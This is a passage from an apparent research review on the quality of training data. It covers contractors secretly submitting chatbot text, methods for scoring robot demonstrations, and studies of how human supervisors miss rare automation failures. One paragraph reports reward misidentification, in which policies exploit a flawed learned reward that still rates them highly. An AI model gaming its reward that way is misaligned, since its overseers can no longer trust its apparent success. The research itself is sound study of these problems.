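Nobody has published an estimate of AI use in the expert answers that laboratories buy comparable to those for surveys and summaries, so the only evidence is reports from inside the industry. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom described seeing people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Keeping AI out does not guarantee careful human work, since a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to rating answers at random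 or deliberately choosing the worst.

Reviewers rely heavily on judgment to detect AI use. An internal document that Cox obtained bans AI detectors as unreliable and tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, in case people learn what to hide. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, though. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes and the others 6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

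In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who collect text online reported noticing model-written answers. Of these, 17 had rejected submissions, often on evidence that nobody could verify.

### What the next model copies

When a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer, fine-tuning trains the new model to imitate an older model. In the Prolific experiments, summaries attributed to models were much more alike than those attributed to people, scoring 46 versus 27 on a measure of similarity. Because the copied text comes from a few popular chatbots, the same habits appear in many contractors' demonstrations, and collecting more data doesn't remove them, just as it wouldn't remove a mistake the contractors shared.

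Suppose an older model opens 60% of its answers with the same phrase, and people do so 5% of the time. If a third of the "human" examples secretly come from that model, a new model that copies the mixture will use the phrase in about 23% of its answers. If the share is 84%, as Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, the new model will use it in about 51%.

This need not get worse with each generation. If contractors switch to the new model and the other two-thirds of the examples still come from people, the figure falls from 23% to 11% in the next round. This calculation assumes that models reproduce frequencies accurately. A model that strongly favours its most probable opening would exaggerate the habit instead. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* quotes Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, who argues that even 10% human data prevents collapse, the severe decline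 that can follow when models train only on other models' text, and thinks collapse is probably not happening in practice.

The supplier also loses information about the contractor. If it checks only finished answers, it measures the contractor and the chatbot together, so it can't tell whether the contractor could have written the answer or would recognise a mistake in it. One worker, called Carol in the HuffPost Greece article, began by using AI to check her work against the guidelines. Later she found it easier to put everything through a model, and she now uses one to create scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files. The supplier would not be able to tell from her output when her own contribution shrank, just as assisted teleoperation can hide that an operator is taking less care.

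### When a model's examples are better

Banning AI can lower the quality of the data. In the Prolific experiments, summaries attributed to models kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for those attributed to people. Among the summaries attributed to people, those written after a direct request not to use a model kept fewer keywords than the rest. A company that wanted accurate summaries, whether from people or models, would have done better with the models of 2023.

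When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on their recordings of people using computers, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screens before and after every action, mark wrong or unnecessary steps, and write out reasoning that could have led to each correct one. They did not train the model to copy the marked steps, but they used Claude's written reflections to teach it how to recover from mistakes. Their best model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test.

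That model was also larger and learned from a different mixture of data, so the written reasoning accounts for only part of the gain, although Wang and colleagues found in their own comparisons that it was an important part. People still supplied all the clicks but recorded no reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the model's reasoning was better than what they would have written.

Excellent human examples can still raise a model above its usual level. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges compared passages by people from graduate writing programmes with passages by AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After the AI was fine-tuned on high-quality books by the author it was imitating, that share fell to about 38%. Those books were by published authors, and an average contractor could not have supplied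 comparable examples. If the fine-tuned model writes better than the people a company can hire, its text may also make better training examples than theirs.

Model-written examples are a reasonable choice where someone can check the answer without relying on the writer, for instance by running a program or verifying a calculation. It matters little whether a person or a model wrote an answer that passes such a check.

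The case for having people work without AI is stronger when the data is supposed to record what people do or prefer. The original study behind the medical summaries investigated how information gets lost as people retell it, and a chatbot's summary is useless for that, even if it is complete. People are also needed where current models fail. An expert hired to correct a model's legal reasoning adds nothing by pasting in an answer from a model that makes the same mistake.

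A company gains little when a contractor secretly submits a model's text, even if the model writes better demonstrations than the contractor would. The company could have prompted the model itself, probably for less money, and would then know which examples came from a person.

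## Scoring, filtering and improving demonstrations

A company that knows where its demonstrations came from still has to decide which ones to train on. **Curation** means scoring demonstrations and then removing the poor ones or giving them less weight. Checking for success is not enough, because clumsy successes also harm a policy. No team can rewatch a collection the size of AgiBot's 207,030 hours, so researchers have developed automatic scores. The simplest use only the recording. Others use information about who made it, how it ranks against other recordings, or how a policy trained on it performs.

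### Scores that need only the recording

One approach is to look for people who do a task the same way each time. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024) calculated up to ten properties of each demonstration, such as path length, jerk and the effort in the robot's joints. They took the range of each property across each person's set of demonstrations, and an algorithm used these ranges to sort the sets into consistent and inconsistent groups. When 24 people taught a robot to press buttons, models trained on consistent sets succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 24% for inconsistent sets. When 30 people taught a robot to move a bottle without spilling, the average scores out of 1 were 0.79 for consistent sets and 0.25 for inconsistent sets.

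Few sets fell into the inconsistent group. Half of the bottle score depended on how smooth and level the robot's motion was, so smoothness was partly built into the result. The measure describes a person's whole set, so it can't pick out one bad recording among good ones. It also counts an operator who makes the same mistake every time as consistent.

Smoothness scores rate each recording separately. *Learning from the Best* (2026) borrows one from rehabilitation science and reports a 16% higher success rate on the hammer-passing task after keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations. It argues that smooth demonstrations are easier to copy because they contain less variation in what people do in the same situation. But it assumes that somebody has already removed the failed demonstrations.

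*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, May 2026) proposed an even simpler score. It uses a Fourier transform to split the gripper's path into slow and fast oscillations, then adds up the power at all frequencies. A low total is supposed to indicate a smooth demonstration. Ranking the recordings for one task took about 10 seconds, while two methods that involve training a model took five and six hours.

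Sojib and colleagues removed the worst-scoring half of 300 demonstrations by 15 lay users, and the trained policies' success rate rose from 31% to 86% on the drink-can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. They also asked five older adults, four of whom gave ages between 79 and 86, to teleoperate a robot to open a microwave, then fine-tuned π0.5 on each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations. When they removed the worst 40% of each person's set, average success rose from 15% to 38%. All five policies improved, though two did so by only one success in 20 trials.

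The score works, but apparently not because it measures smoothness. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that adding up the power at all frequencies gives

$$W = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2$$

where *x_t* is the gripper's position at moment *t* and *T* is the number of moments recorded. The order of the positions makes no difference. Shuffling a graceful movement into a series of random jumps would leave its score unchanged. Because the average squared distance from the origin varied little between recordings of the same task, the score was close to a constant times *T*². Someone who follows exactly the same path at half the speed therefore gets about four times the score.

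On the nut task, ranking demonstrations by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by length (a correlation of 0.999), and both methods kept the same 150 out of 300. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) also warns that scores for choosing training data can rely on duration as a shortcut.

### ILEED: learning who is good at what

Companies usually know which operator made each recording. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses this information in a method called ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's expertise while training the policy and doesn't need labels identifying the experts.

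The method first gives demonstrator *i* an expertise level in each situation *s*:

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

Here *f*(*s*) lists how much each of several skills matters in the situation, and *ω_i* lists how good the person is at each. The method multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. The function *σ* then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

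Next, ILEED assumes that people mix the best policy, *π**, with random choice. If there are |*A*| possible actions, the probability that demonstrator *i* takes action *a* is

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Suppose there are four actions, one of which is clearly right. Someone with an expertise of 0.8 takes the right one with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 85%, and each of the others with probability 5%. For robot movements, which can take any value, ILEED keeps the best policy's movement as the centre and divides the policy's variance by the person's expertise, *ρ*, so less expert people's movements vary more widely around that centre.

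Training then jointly adjusts the policy, the skills each situation calls for and the skills each person has to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. The loss is the behaviour-cloning loss with *π_i* in place of a single policy, and it becomes ordinary behaviour cloning if every expertise level is 1. After training, the robot runs only the estimate of *π**.

This gives unreliable operators less influence. If one operator with an expertise of 1 moves 10 millimetres and another with an expertise of 0.25 moves 15, the best single estimate is 11 millimetres, rather than the plain average of 12.5.

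This can work without an answer key because random errors don't match one another. In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues combined one nearly perfect demonstrator with nine who acted almost entirely at random. Their method, ILEED, scored 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, and behaviour cloning scored 0.18.

Its results on human data were more modest. The table compares its success on the nut task with that of Mandlekar and colleagues' policy with memory.

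| Demonstrators | Policy with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Adequate pair | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Experienced pair | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six people | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED gained 7 to 8 points when it learned from two people of similar skill, 3 to 4 points when it learned from two such pairs combined, and nothing when it learned from all six people. Knowing who gave each demonstration should help most when the demonstrators differ most, so some of the improvement probably has another cause. Each figure averages only three training runs.

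The method did better at measuring people's expertise. Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED only their moves in endgames with kings and pawns. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups were practically equal.

Another experiment tested whether ILEED could combine different demonstrators' strengths. Three simulated demonstrators each performed one of three tasks well and the other two almost at random. ILEED's policy scored 0.70 on average, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so modelling expertise slightly reduces performance when there is nothing to correct.

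The main weakness is that the method assumes mistakes are random. If four of six operators overshoot by 5 millimetres, the policy that best fits the recordings will probably overshoot too, and the two accurate operators will appear less expert. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of human error is simple and suggest extending it beyond noisy actions.

### Learning the goal from a ranking

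Even perfect weighting leaves a policy that copies people. If the learner could work out what they were trying to do, it might do it better than they can. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give each situation *s* a reward *r*(*s*), so that better demonstrations get higher totals. The probability it assigns to demonstration *j* being better than demonstration *i* is

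$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j} r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i} r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j} r(s)}$$

If the totals are 3 and 5, the network gives the second demonstration an 88% chance of being better. Training raises this probability if the ranking places the second demonstration higher and lowers it otherwise. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

T-REX compares short stretches of demonstrations, so a few demonstrations provide many comparisons. Brown and colleagues used 9 to 40 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs of 50-step stretches for three simulated robots learning to run. Across their running tasks and Atari games, the learned policy often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. But in the running tasks, the demonstrators were programs that had been only partly trained, and the researchers ranked their demonstrations by true score. People's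 rankings are less exact, although T-REX tolerated some errors.

The learned reward can also be wrong in ways that checking the rankings does not reveal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward networks on more than 52,000 comparisons. The networks predicted new comparisons about as well as those they had trained on. But policies that maximised the learned reward performed very poorly, and the networks still gave them higher rewards than policies trained on the true reward. A network can predict rankings from something that accompanies success, and the policy then pursues that instead of success. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a counterexample with one decision and three actions in which T-REX's method fails to recover the right reward.

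Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid both the ranking and the learned reward. They assume that people aim for an acceptable result, which may be far from the best one. A novice may be content to land a simulated spacecraft without crashing, however jerky the descent. The method takes a list of quantities to keep low, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, and trains the policy to score lower than the demonstrator on every one by a margin. If it does, the demonstrator should find the result acceptable however they weigh those quantities. The guarantee does not cover anything missing from the list.

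Both methods require practice by reinforcement learning, which is much easier in a simulator than on a robot that can break things.

### Tracing success back to single demonstrations

Another way to judge a demonstration is by its effect on the finished policy. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would measure this, but 300 demonstrations would take 300 rounds of training. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the effect with influence functions, which calculate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more.

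They first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. Each run *τ* gets a score *R* of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of demonstration *ξ* is then approximately

$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where *m* is the number of runs and *H* the number of steps in each. The term *ψ* estimates how much more probable the policy's action *a'* would become if the demonstrated action *a* had more weight in training. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging actions in successful runs and loses it for encouraging actions in failed ones. This depends on correct labels. If the person watching the runs misses a half-turned screw, the demonstrations behind that failure gain credit.

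The method can find faults that are not apparent in the recordings. Agia and colleagues taught a robot to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background. The policy learned this coincidence and often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, which made that book fall. Using CUPID to remove the demonstrations that encouraged this raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. All of those demonstrations were successful, and there is no reason to expect that a smoothness score would have excluded them.

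Others have had less success with CUPID. When Sojib and colleagues used it to halve the nut data, the success rate fell from 87% to 77%, and on the lay users' drink-can data it fell from 31% to 21%. Xu and colleagues scored the nut demonstrations with three separately trained policies, and their rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31. The scoring alone took 36 hours on a graphics processor. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which presents a newer influence method, reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than methods based on situations and actions alone.

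### An audit of seven metrics

The inventors of a metric usually choose the data they test it on. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) compared seven metrics by deliberately damaging demonstrations. A program demonstrated the task, which was to pick up a simulated object and carry it to a goal. Bedi altered 40% of the demonstrations and ran the metrics without labels showing which ones. Some sets contained subtle disturbances such as shaky movements, a tremor or a recording that stopped too soon. In others, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

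Five metrics used only the actions: their smoothness, their variability, the recording length, a combined score, and an isolation forest, which detects recordings with unusual statistics. The other two, nearest neighbours and trajectory alignment, also used the path. Nearest neighbours compares each recording with the most similar ones, and trajectory alignment compares it with the whole set. Bedi trained every policy on 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data could not explain the differences.

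| Demonstrations used | Success, subtle disturbances | Success, gripper opens too early |
|---|---|---|
| All, including damaged ones | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by isolation forest | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Chosen by smoothness | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Chosen by length | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Chosen by combined score | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| Chosen by variability | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Chosen by trajectory alignment | not reported | 37.3% |
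| Chosen by nearest neighbours | not reported | 48.0% |
| Undamaged only | 72.0% | 62.7% |

With subtle disturbances, the isolation forest recovered 16.0 of the 16.7 points lost. When the gripper opened too early, the isolation forest recovered nothing, and the best metric, nearest neighbours, recovered 12.0 of 26.7 points, or about 45%, although Bedi calls this a third. Opening the gripper is a normal action, so doing it at the wrong moment barely changes the statistics of the movement. Smoothness scores even tended to favour the faulty runs, with a randomly chosen clean demonstration scoring better than a randomly chosen faulty one only 24% of the time.

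Detecting faults did not guarantee a better policy either. Trajectory alignment ranked the clean demonstration higher in 76% of such pairs, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected did barely better than one trained on all of them. A metric that removes many faulty demonstrations may also remove good ones that the policy needs.

The success rates are uncertain. Each is an average of three training runs, and for one metric the results varied by about 20 points from run to run. Smoothness was no better than chance at detecting subtle disturbances, yet the demonstrations it selected led to 70.0% success, which may be partly luck. Bedi also used a very simple simulator and picked the two kinds of damage so that one would show up in the actions and the other only in the path, but human mistakes don't fall neatly into these two kinds.

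Bedi's follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), ranked the metrics differently. Trajectory alignment and a combined score did almost as well as perfect filtering, while nearest neighbours varied so much that a single attempt might bring no benefit. The paper recommends cutting demonstrations to the same length before scoring them, and judging a metric by the resulting policy. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), choosing metrics separately for each phase of a task was not the best strategy on any of three tasks.

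### Does filtering beat using everything?

Xu and colleagues tested several methods for selecting human demonstrations. They trained diffusion policies on subsets that these methods chose from the 300 nut demonstrations by the group of six, and compared them with policies trained on random subsets of the same size. Policies trained on all 300 succeeded 79.7% of the time.

| Share kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID | Most varied paths |
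|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations was clearly better than keeping a random half, but slightly worse than keeping them all. No selection was significantly better than the full set, although the data don't rule out a gain of a few points from dropping only the worst quarter.

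Selecting for variety did real harm. The method in the last column keeps the demonstrations that add most to the range of path shapes. At 25%, it kept 51 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair and two from the experienced pair, probably because clumsy paths vary more than good ones.

The testing method can also make filtering appear to help. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several points in training, with 50 trials at each, and reported its best result. Measured this way, removing the longest quarter of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version of each policy, with 200 trials, success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% after filtering. Picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones, but the researchers changed several things at once and can't tell how much each mattered.

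These results may be consistent with the large gains on the lay users' data, because filtering helps most when the worst recordings are very bad, and the weaker operators in the group of six still produced useful recordings. Agia and colleagues found similar differences between tasks. About 15% of the data was enough for the simple task of lifting an object, but removing almost any demonstration of the nut task made the policy worse.

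### Helping people while they record

Filtering wastes the time of whoever made the rejected recordings. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, instead guide people towards demonstrations that fit the existing ones. They train five copies of a policy on one skilled person's demonstrations and score each new action *a* in situation *s*:

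$$M(s,a)=\begin{cases}1-\min\left(\dfrac{(\pi(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right) & \text{if the situation is familiar}\\[6pt] 1 & \text{if it is new}\end{cases}$$

A situation is familiar if the five copies of the policy produce similar actions. In familiar situations, the score falls as the person's action moves further from the policy's action *π*(*s*), and reaches zero when the squared difference is *λ*. In new situations any action is accepted, because there is no reliable policy action to compare it with.

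The operator first watches five examples of the existing style. While the operator records a demonstration, a light turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the actions score zero, the system rejects the demonstration, shows the operator the three worst moments and plays a similar example from the original set.

| Task | Original data only | Plus unguided demonstrations | Plus unguided ones, filtered | Plus guided demonstrations |
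|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a round nut | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Putting a hammer in a drawer | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Sliding an egg onto a plate | 60% | 30% | not tested | 85% |

Adding unguided demonstrations made all three policies worse. Filtering them afterwards with the same score hardly helped, so guiding people while they demonstrated was more effective than selecting from their demonstrations later. In the egg task, the original demonstrator had tilted the pan forward, but some others tilted it sideways. The policy combined the two movements and failed.

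The hammer and egg studies each had only four participants, all of whom recorded demonstrations without guidance first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The nut study divided 16 people between the two conditions and found a smaller difference of 6 points.

Operators can also get feedback after each attempt. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar et al., May 2026) describes a system at Siemens that combines a vision-language model, which tracks the task on video, with measurements of jerk, pauses, gripper use and how close the robot is to its limits. A language model then generates feedback on what went wrong, when, and what to change. After some failed handovers, for example, the feedback was to grip the object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand.

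The system caught 24 of 28 failures among 100 recorded attempts and wrongly flagged two successes. It missed some failures because something blocked the camera's view. Feedback took 20 to 43 seconds to arrive, longer than the 15 seconds an expert needed to review an attempt, but the system doesn't require an expert to be present.

Three novices then tried it. When passing an object from one robot hand to the other, the novice who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who didn't. Only one person received feedback, so the gap could easily reflect a difference in talent. The measure also favored the person who was told about errors, because an attempt counted as successful if it contained no more than three. Narayanan and colleagues did not train policies on the recordings.

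### What filtering removes

An operator who misses the nut and tries again produces a longer and usually jerkier recording than one who succeeds the first time. Filtering by length, jerk or total power will therefore tend to remove the recoveries that a policy needs after its own mistakes. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that weaker operators' recordings contain useful recoveries, but their score only limits how much of this material is removed and does not distinguish recoveries from dithering. None of these studies measured how many recoveries a filter removed.

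Agia and colleagues found direct evidence that filters can discard a rare method that works. Their robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the cameras could not show, and sliding stopped working. The policy had learned only to slide, so it failed every time. Two scores that included a measure of quality rated the pick-and-place demonstrations lower because they varied more, and policies trained on the demonstrations these scores selected kept sliding the bin. Policies trained on the demonstrations selected by CUPID's ordinary score, which uses only success and failure, succeeded 84–88% of the time.

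CUPID could do this because the researchers had run the policy with the altered bin. If they had tested it only with the original bin, sliding would have worked and no result would have favoured the alternative.

Filtering recordings can also exclude most of the work of some demonstrators. When Xu and colleagues kept the shortest quarter of the nut demonstrations, 60 of the 75 came from the experienced pair and three from the inexperienced pair. The same filter would also remove most recordings by a slow but careful person. Sojib and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each older adult's recordings only with that person's other recordings. If a company pooled the older adults' recordings with those of 25-year-olds, filtering by the total-power score would probably remove most of the older adults' work, but nobody has tested this.

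Left-handed people face a different risk, which is also untested. If one operator in ten reaches from the left and a filter drops the most unusual 10% of recordings, it could drop all of that person's work, however good. Gandhi and colleagues' system would also show that person a red light, because it treats the original demonstrator's habits as correct. In their example, if the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same. This matters little in a factory where any order will do, but it matters more in the home of someone who wants the robot to do things their way.

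A company can reduce these losses by ranking recordings within each operator's set and by comparing every policy trained on filtered data with one trained on all the recordings. It can also keep poor recordings and mark them as poor, as Physical Intelligence does with *π*0.6*, so that the policy can still learn from the recoveries in them.

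## How well people watch machines that seldom fail

CUPID and similar methods choose training data according to which of a policy's attempts succeeded, so they depend on somebody noticing the failures. As the policy improves, the person watching has to wait longer for each failure. Psychologists began measuring this kind of watching during the Second World War, when British aircrews were searching for German submarines by radar.

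### Mackworth's clock

The radar observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more submarines as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth devised a test that reproduced the monotony of the job without the flying. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface by the same distance every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it.

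People's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Others rested for half an hour after watching for half an hour, and their performance had recovered completely when they resumed.

Mackworth also gave people something else to attend to. Some had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Others had a second display on which an aircraft flew into a danger zone. Mackworth warned them to expect more skips while it was there, but the warning made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that interruptions and feedback could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's tests, but that urging people to be especially attentive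 had no effect. The phone call may therefore have helped by interrupting the watch, regardless of its message.

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the **vigilance decrement**. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, it began within the first few minutes. If watching robots is like watching radar screens, someone watching Physical Intelligence's 13-hour espresso run would have reached a low level of attention within the first hour.

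### Overlooking a fault or doubting it

Someone who reports fewer faults may have become worse at telling faults from normal events, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

*H* is the share of faults that the person reports, and *F* is the share of normal events that the person reports as faults. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person can tell faults from normal events. The criterion, *c*, rises as the person becomes more reluctant to report a fault.

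Suppose an inspector catches 80% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. An hour later, the inspector catches 70% and wrongly rejects 5.5%. Sensitivity is about 2.1 both times, so the inspector can still tell good parts from faulty ones equally well but has become less willing to reject them. If the wrong rejections had stayed at 10%, sensitivity would have fallen to 1.8.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter criterion that year, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A later meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell in a wide variety of tasks. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that people in modern vigilance tasks hardly ever report a fault that isn't there. If the false-alarm rate *F* is already close to zero, it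 can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate *H* and looks like a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, they had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's words also included creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only these creatures with the real targets, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate say it would be unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls in any job. They also point out that a person who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, which can look like lower sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

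This difference affects what would help someone supervising a robot. A closer camera could help a supervisor who can no longer tell a loose screw from a tight one. It would help less if the supervisor suspects the screw is loose but takes over late because they wait to be sure.

People may become stricter about what they report as a fault because they learn how rare faults are. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer, moving towards the real rate. Part of the vigilance decrement would then be a reasonable adjustment to experience, though people would still miss more faults.

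### Why attention falls

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. If so, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite several experiments that found this, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their detection began to fall at the first signal.

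But Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours in tasks with 6 to 36 places to watch. People missed many signals, but at a steady rate. It is also unclear what resource would be exhausted. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that the brain's energy use is nearly constant between task and rest, and that local blood flow differs by 5% at most. They suggest that the brain accumulates strengthened connections between its cells rather than running out of fuel.

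The opposite explanation is underload, in which the task demands so little that people get bored and withdraw their attention. If so, giving them more to do should help. In some experiments, people did perform worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once. Each explanation may be correct at a different level of demand. In one experiment, attention fell markedly under low and high mental load but not in between, although researchers have not always replicated this result.

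A third account is that people's minds wander. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people supervised a simulated drone whose autopilot steered it round obstacles. About every two minutes, they were asked on a second screen what they had just been thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the task, such as memories or the person's last meal, made up 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten minutes of the 50-minute session. When people's minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which suggests they were putting less effort into it.

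Each person did this twice, on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong way round an obstacle in 27 of 67 manoeuvres, and in the other it did so in 5. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, but their minds did not wander detectably more often. However, a 7% failure rate is still high, so the experiment can't rule out more mind wandering with an autopilot as reliable as a commercial one. Sixteen people are also too few to detect a small difference.

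Hemmerich and colleagues report that offering a reward during a watch briefly improves performance. This fits the idea that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. The improvement is harder to explain if their capacity has run out, unless they were holding some in reserve. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, which seems right given how much results vary between tasks.

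### Checking a reliable machine less

A radar observer searches for the signal, while someone who supervises an automated system checks whether the system has searched properly, usually alongside other work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how this supervisory role affects people's monitoring.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an experiment in which people who were not pilots did three tasks on a flight simulator: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines for faults. When they did all three by hand, they detected more than 70% of the engine faults. The researchers then automated the engine monitoring. The participants still did the other two tasks by hand and had to catch any fault the automation missed.

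They now detected substantially fewer faults. After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied during the session. But when Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor the automation, those people detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

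**Complacency** means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, explain that people who miss automation failures also look less often at the part of the screen that shows what the automation is doing. Moving this display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so having the information in view is not enough. Both experts and beginners become complacent. In another experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand.

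Checking less often can be reasonable. Suppose a robot that folds towels fails once in 1,000 attempts, and its supervisor checks every tenth towel. The supervisor will miss nine failures out of ten, but fewer than one towel in 1,000 will be badly folded without anyone knowing. If the supervisor has other useful work, checking this rarely may be a good use of time. The same rate of checking would be reckless for a self-driving car. Some researchers therefore argue against calling a person complacent for missing a failure without first working out how often that person should have checked.

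If the towel recordings also serve as training data, missing nine failures in ten means that those nine will be labelled "success". Checking that is adequate for the laundry may therefore be inadequate for training the next policy.

### Taking over after a long wait

Even a supervisor who notices a failure at once may not know what to do about it. The **out-of-the-loop problem** is the difficulty of noticing a failure and taking over after a period of only watching. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) helped people make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the program fail.

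Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had switched from working things out themselves to passively receiving information. Those who kept more control lost less of it. Fading skills can also make a takeover harder, but a single experimental session is too short to test that.

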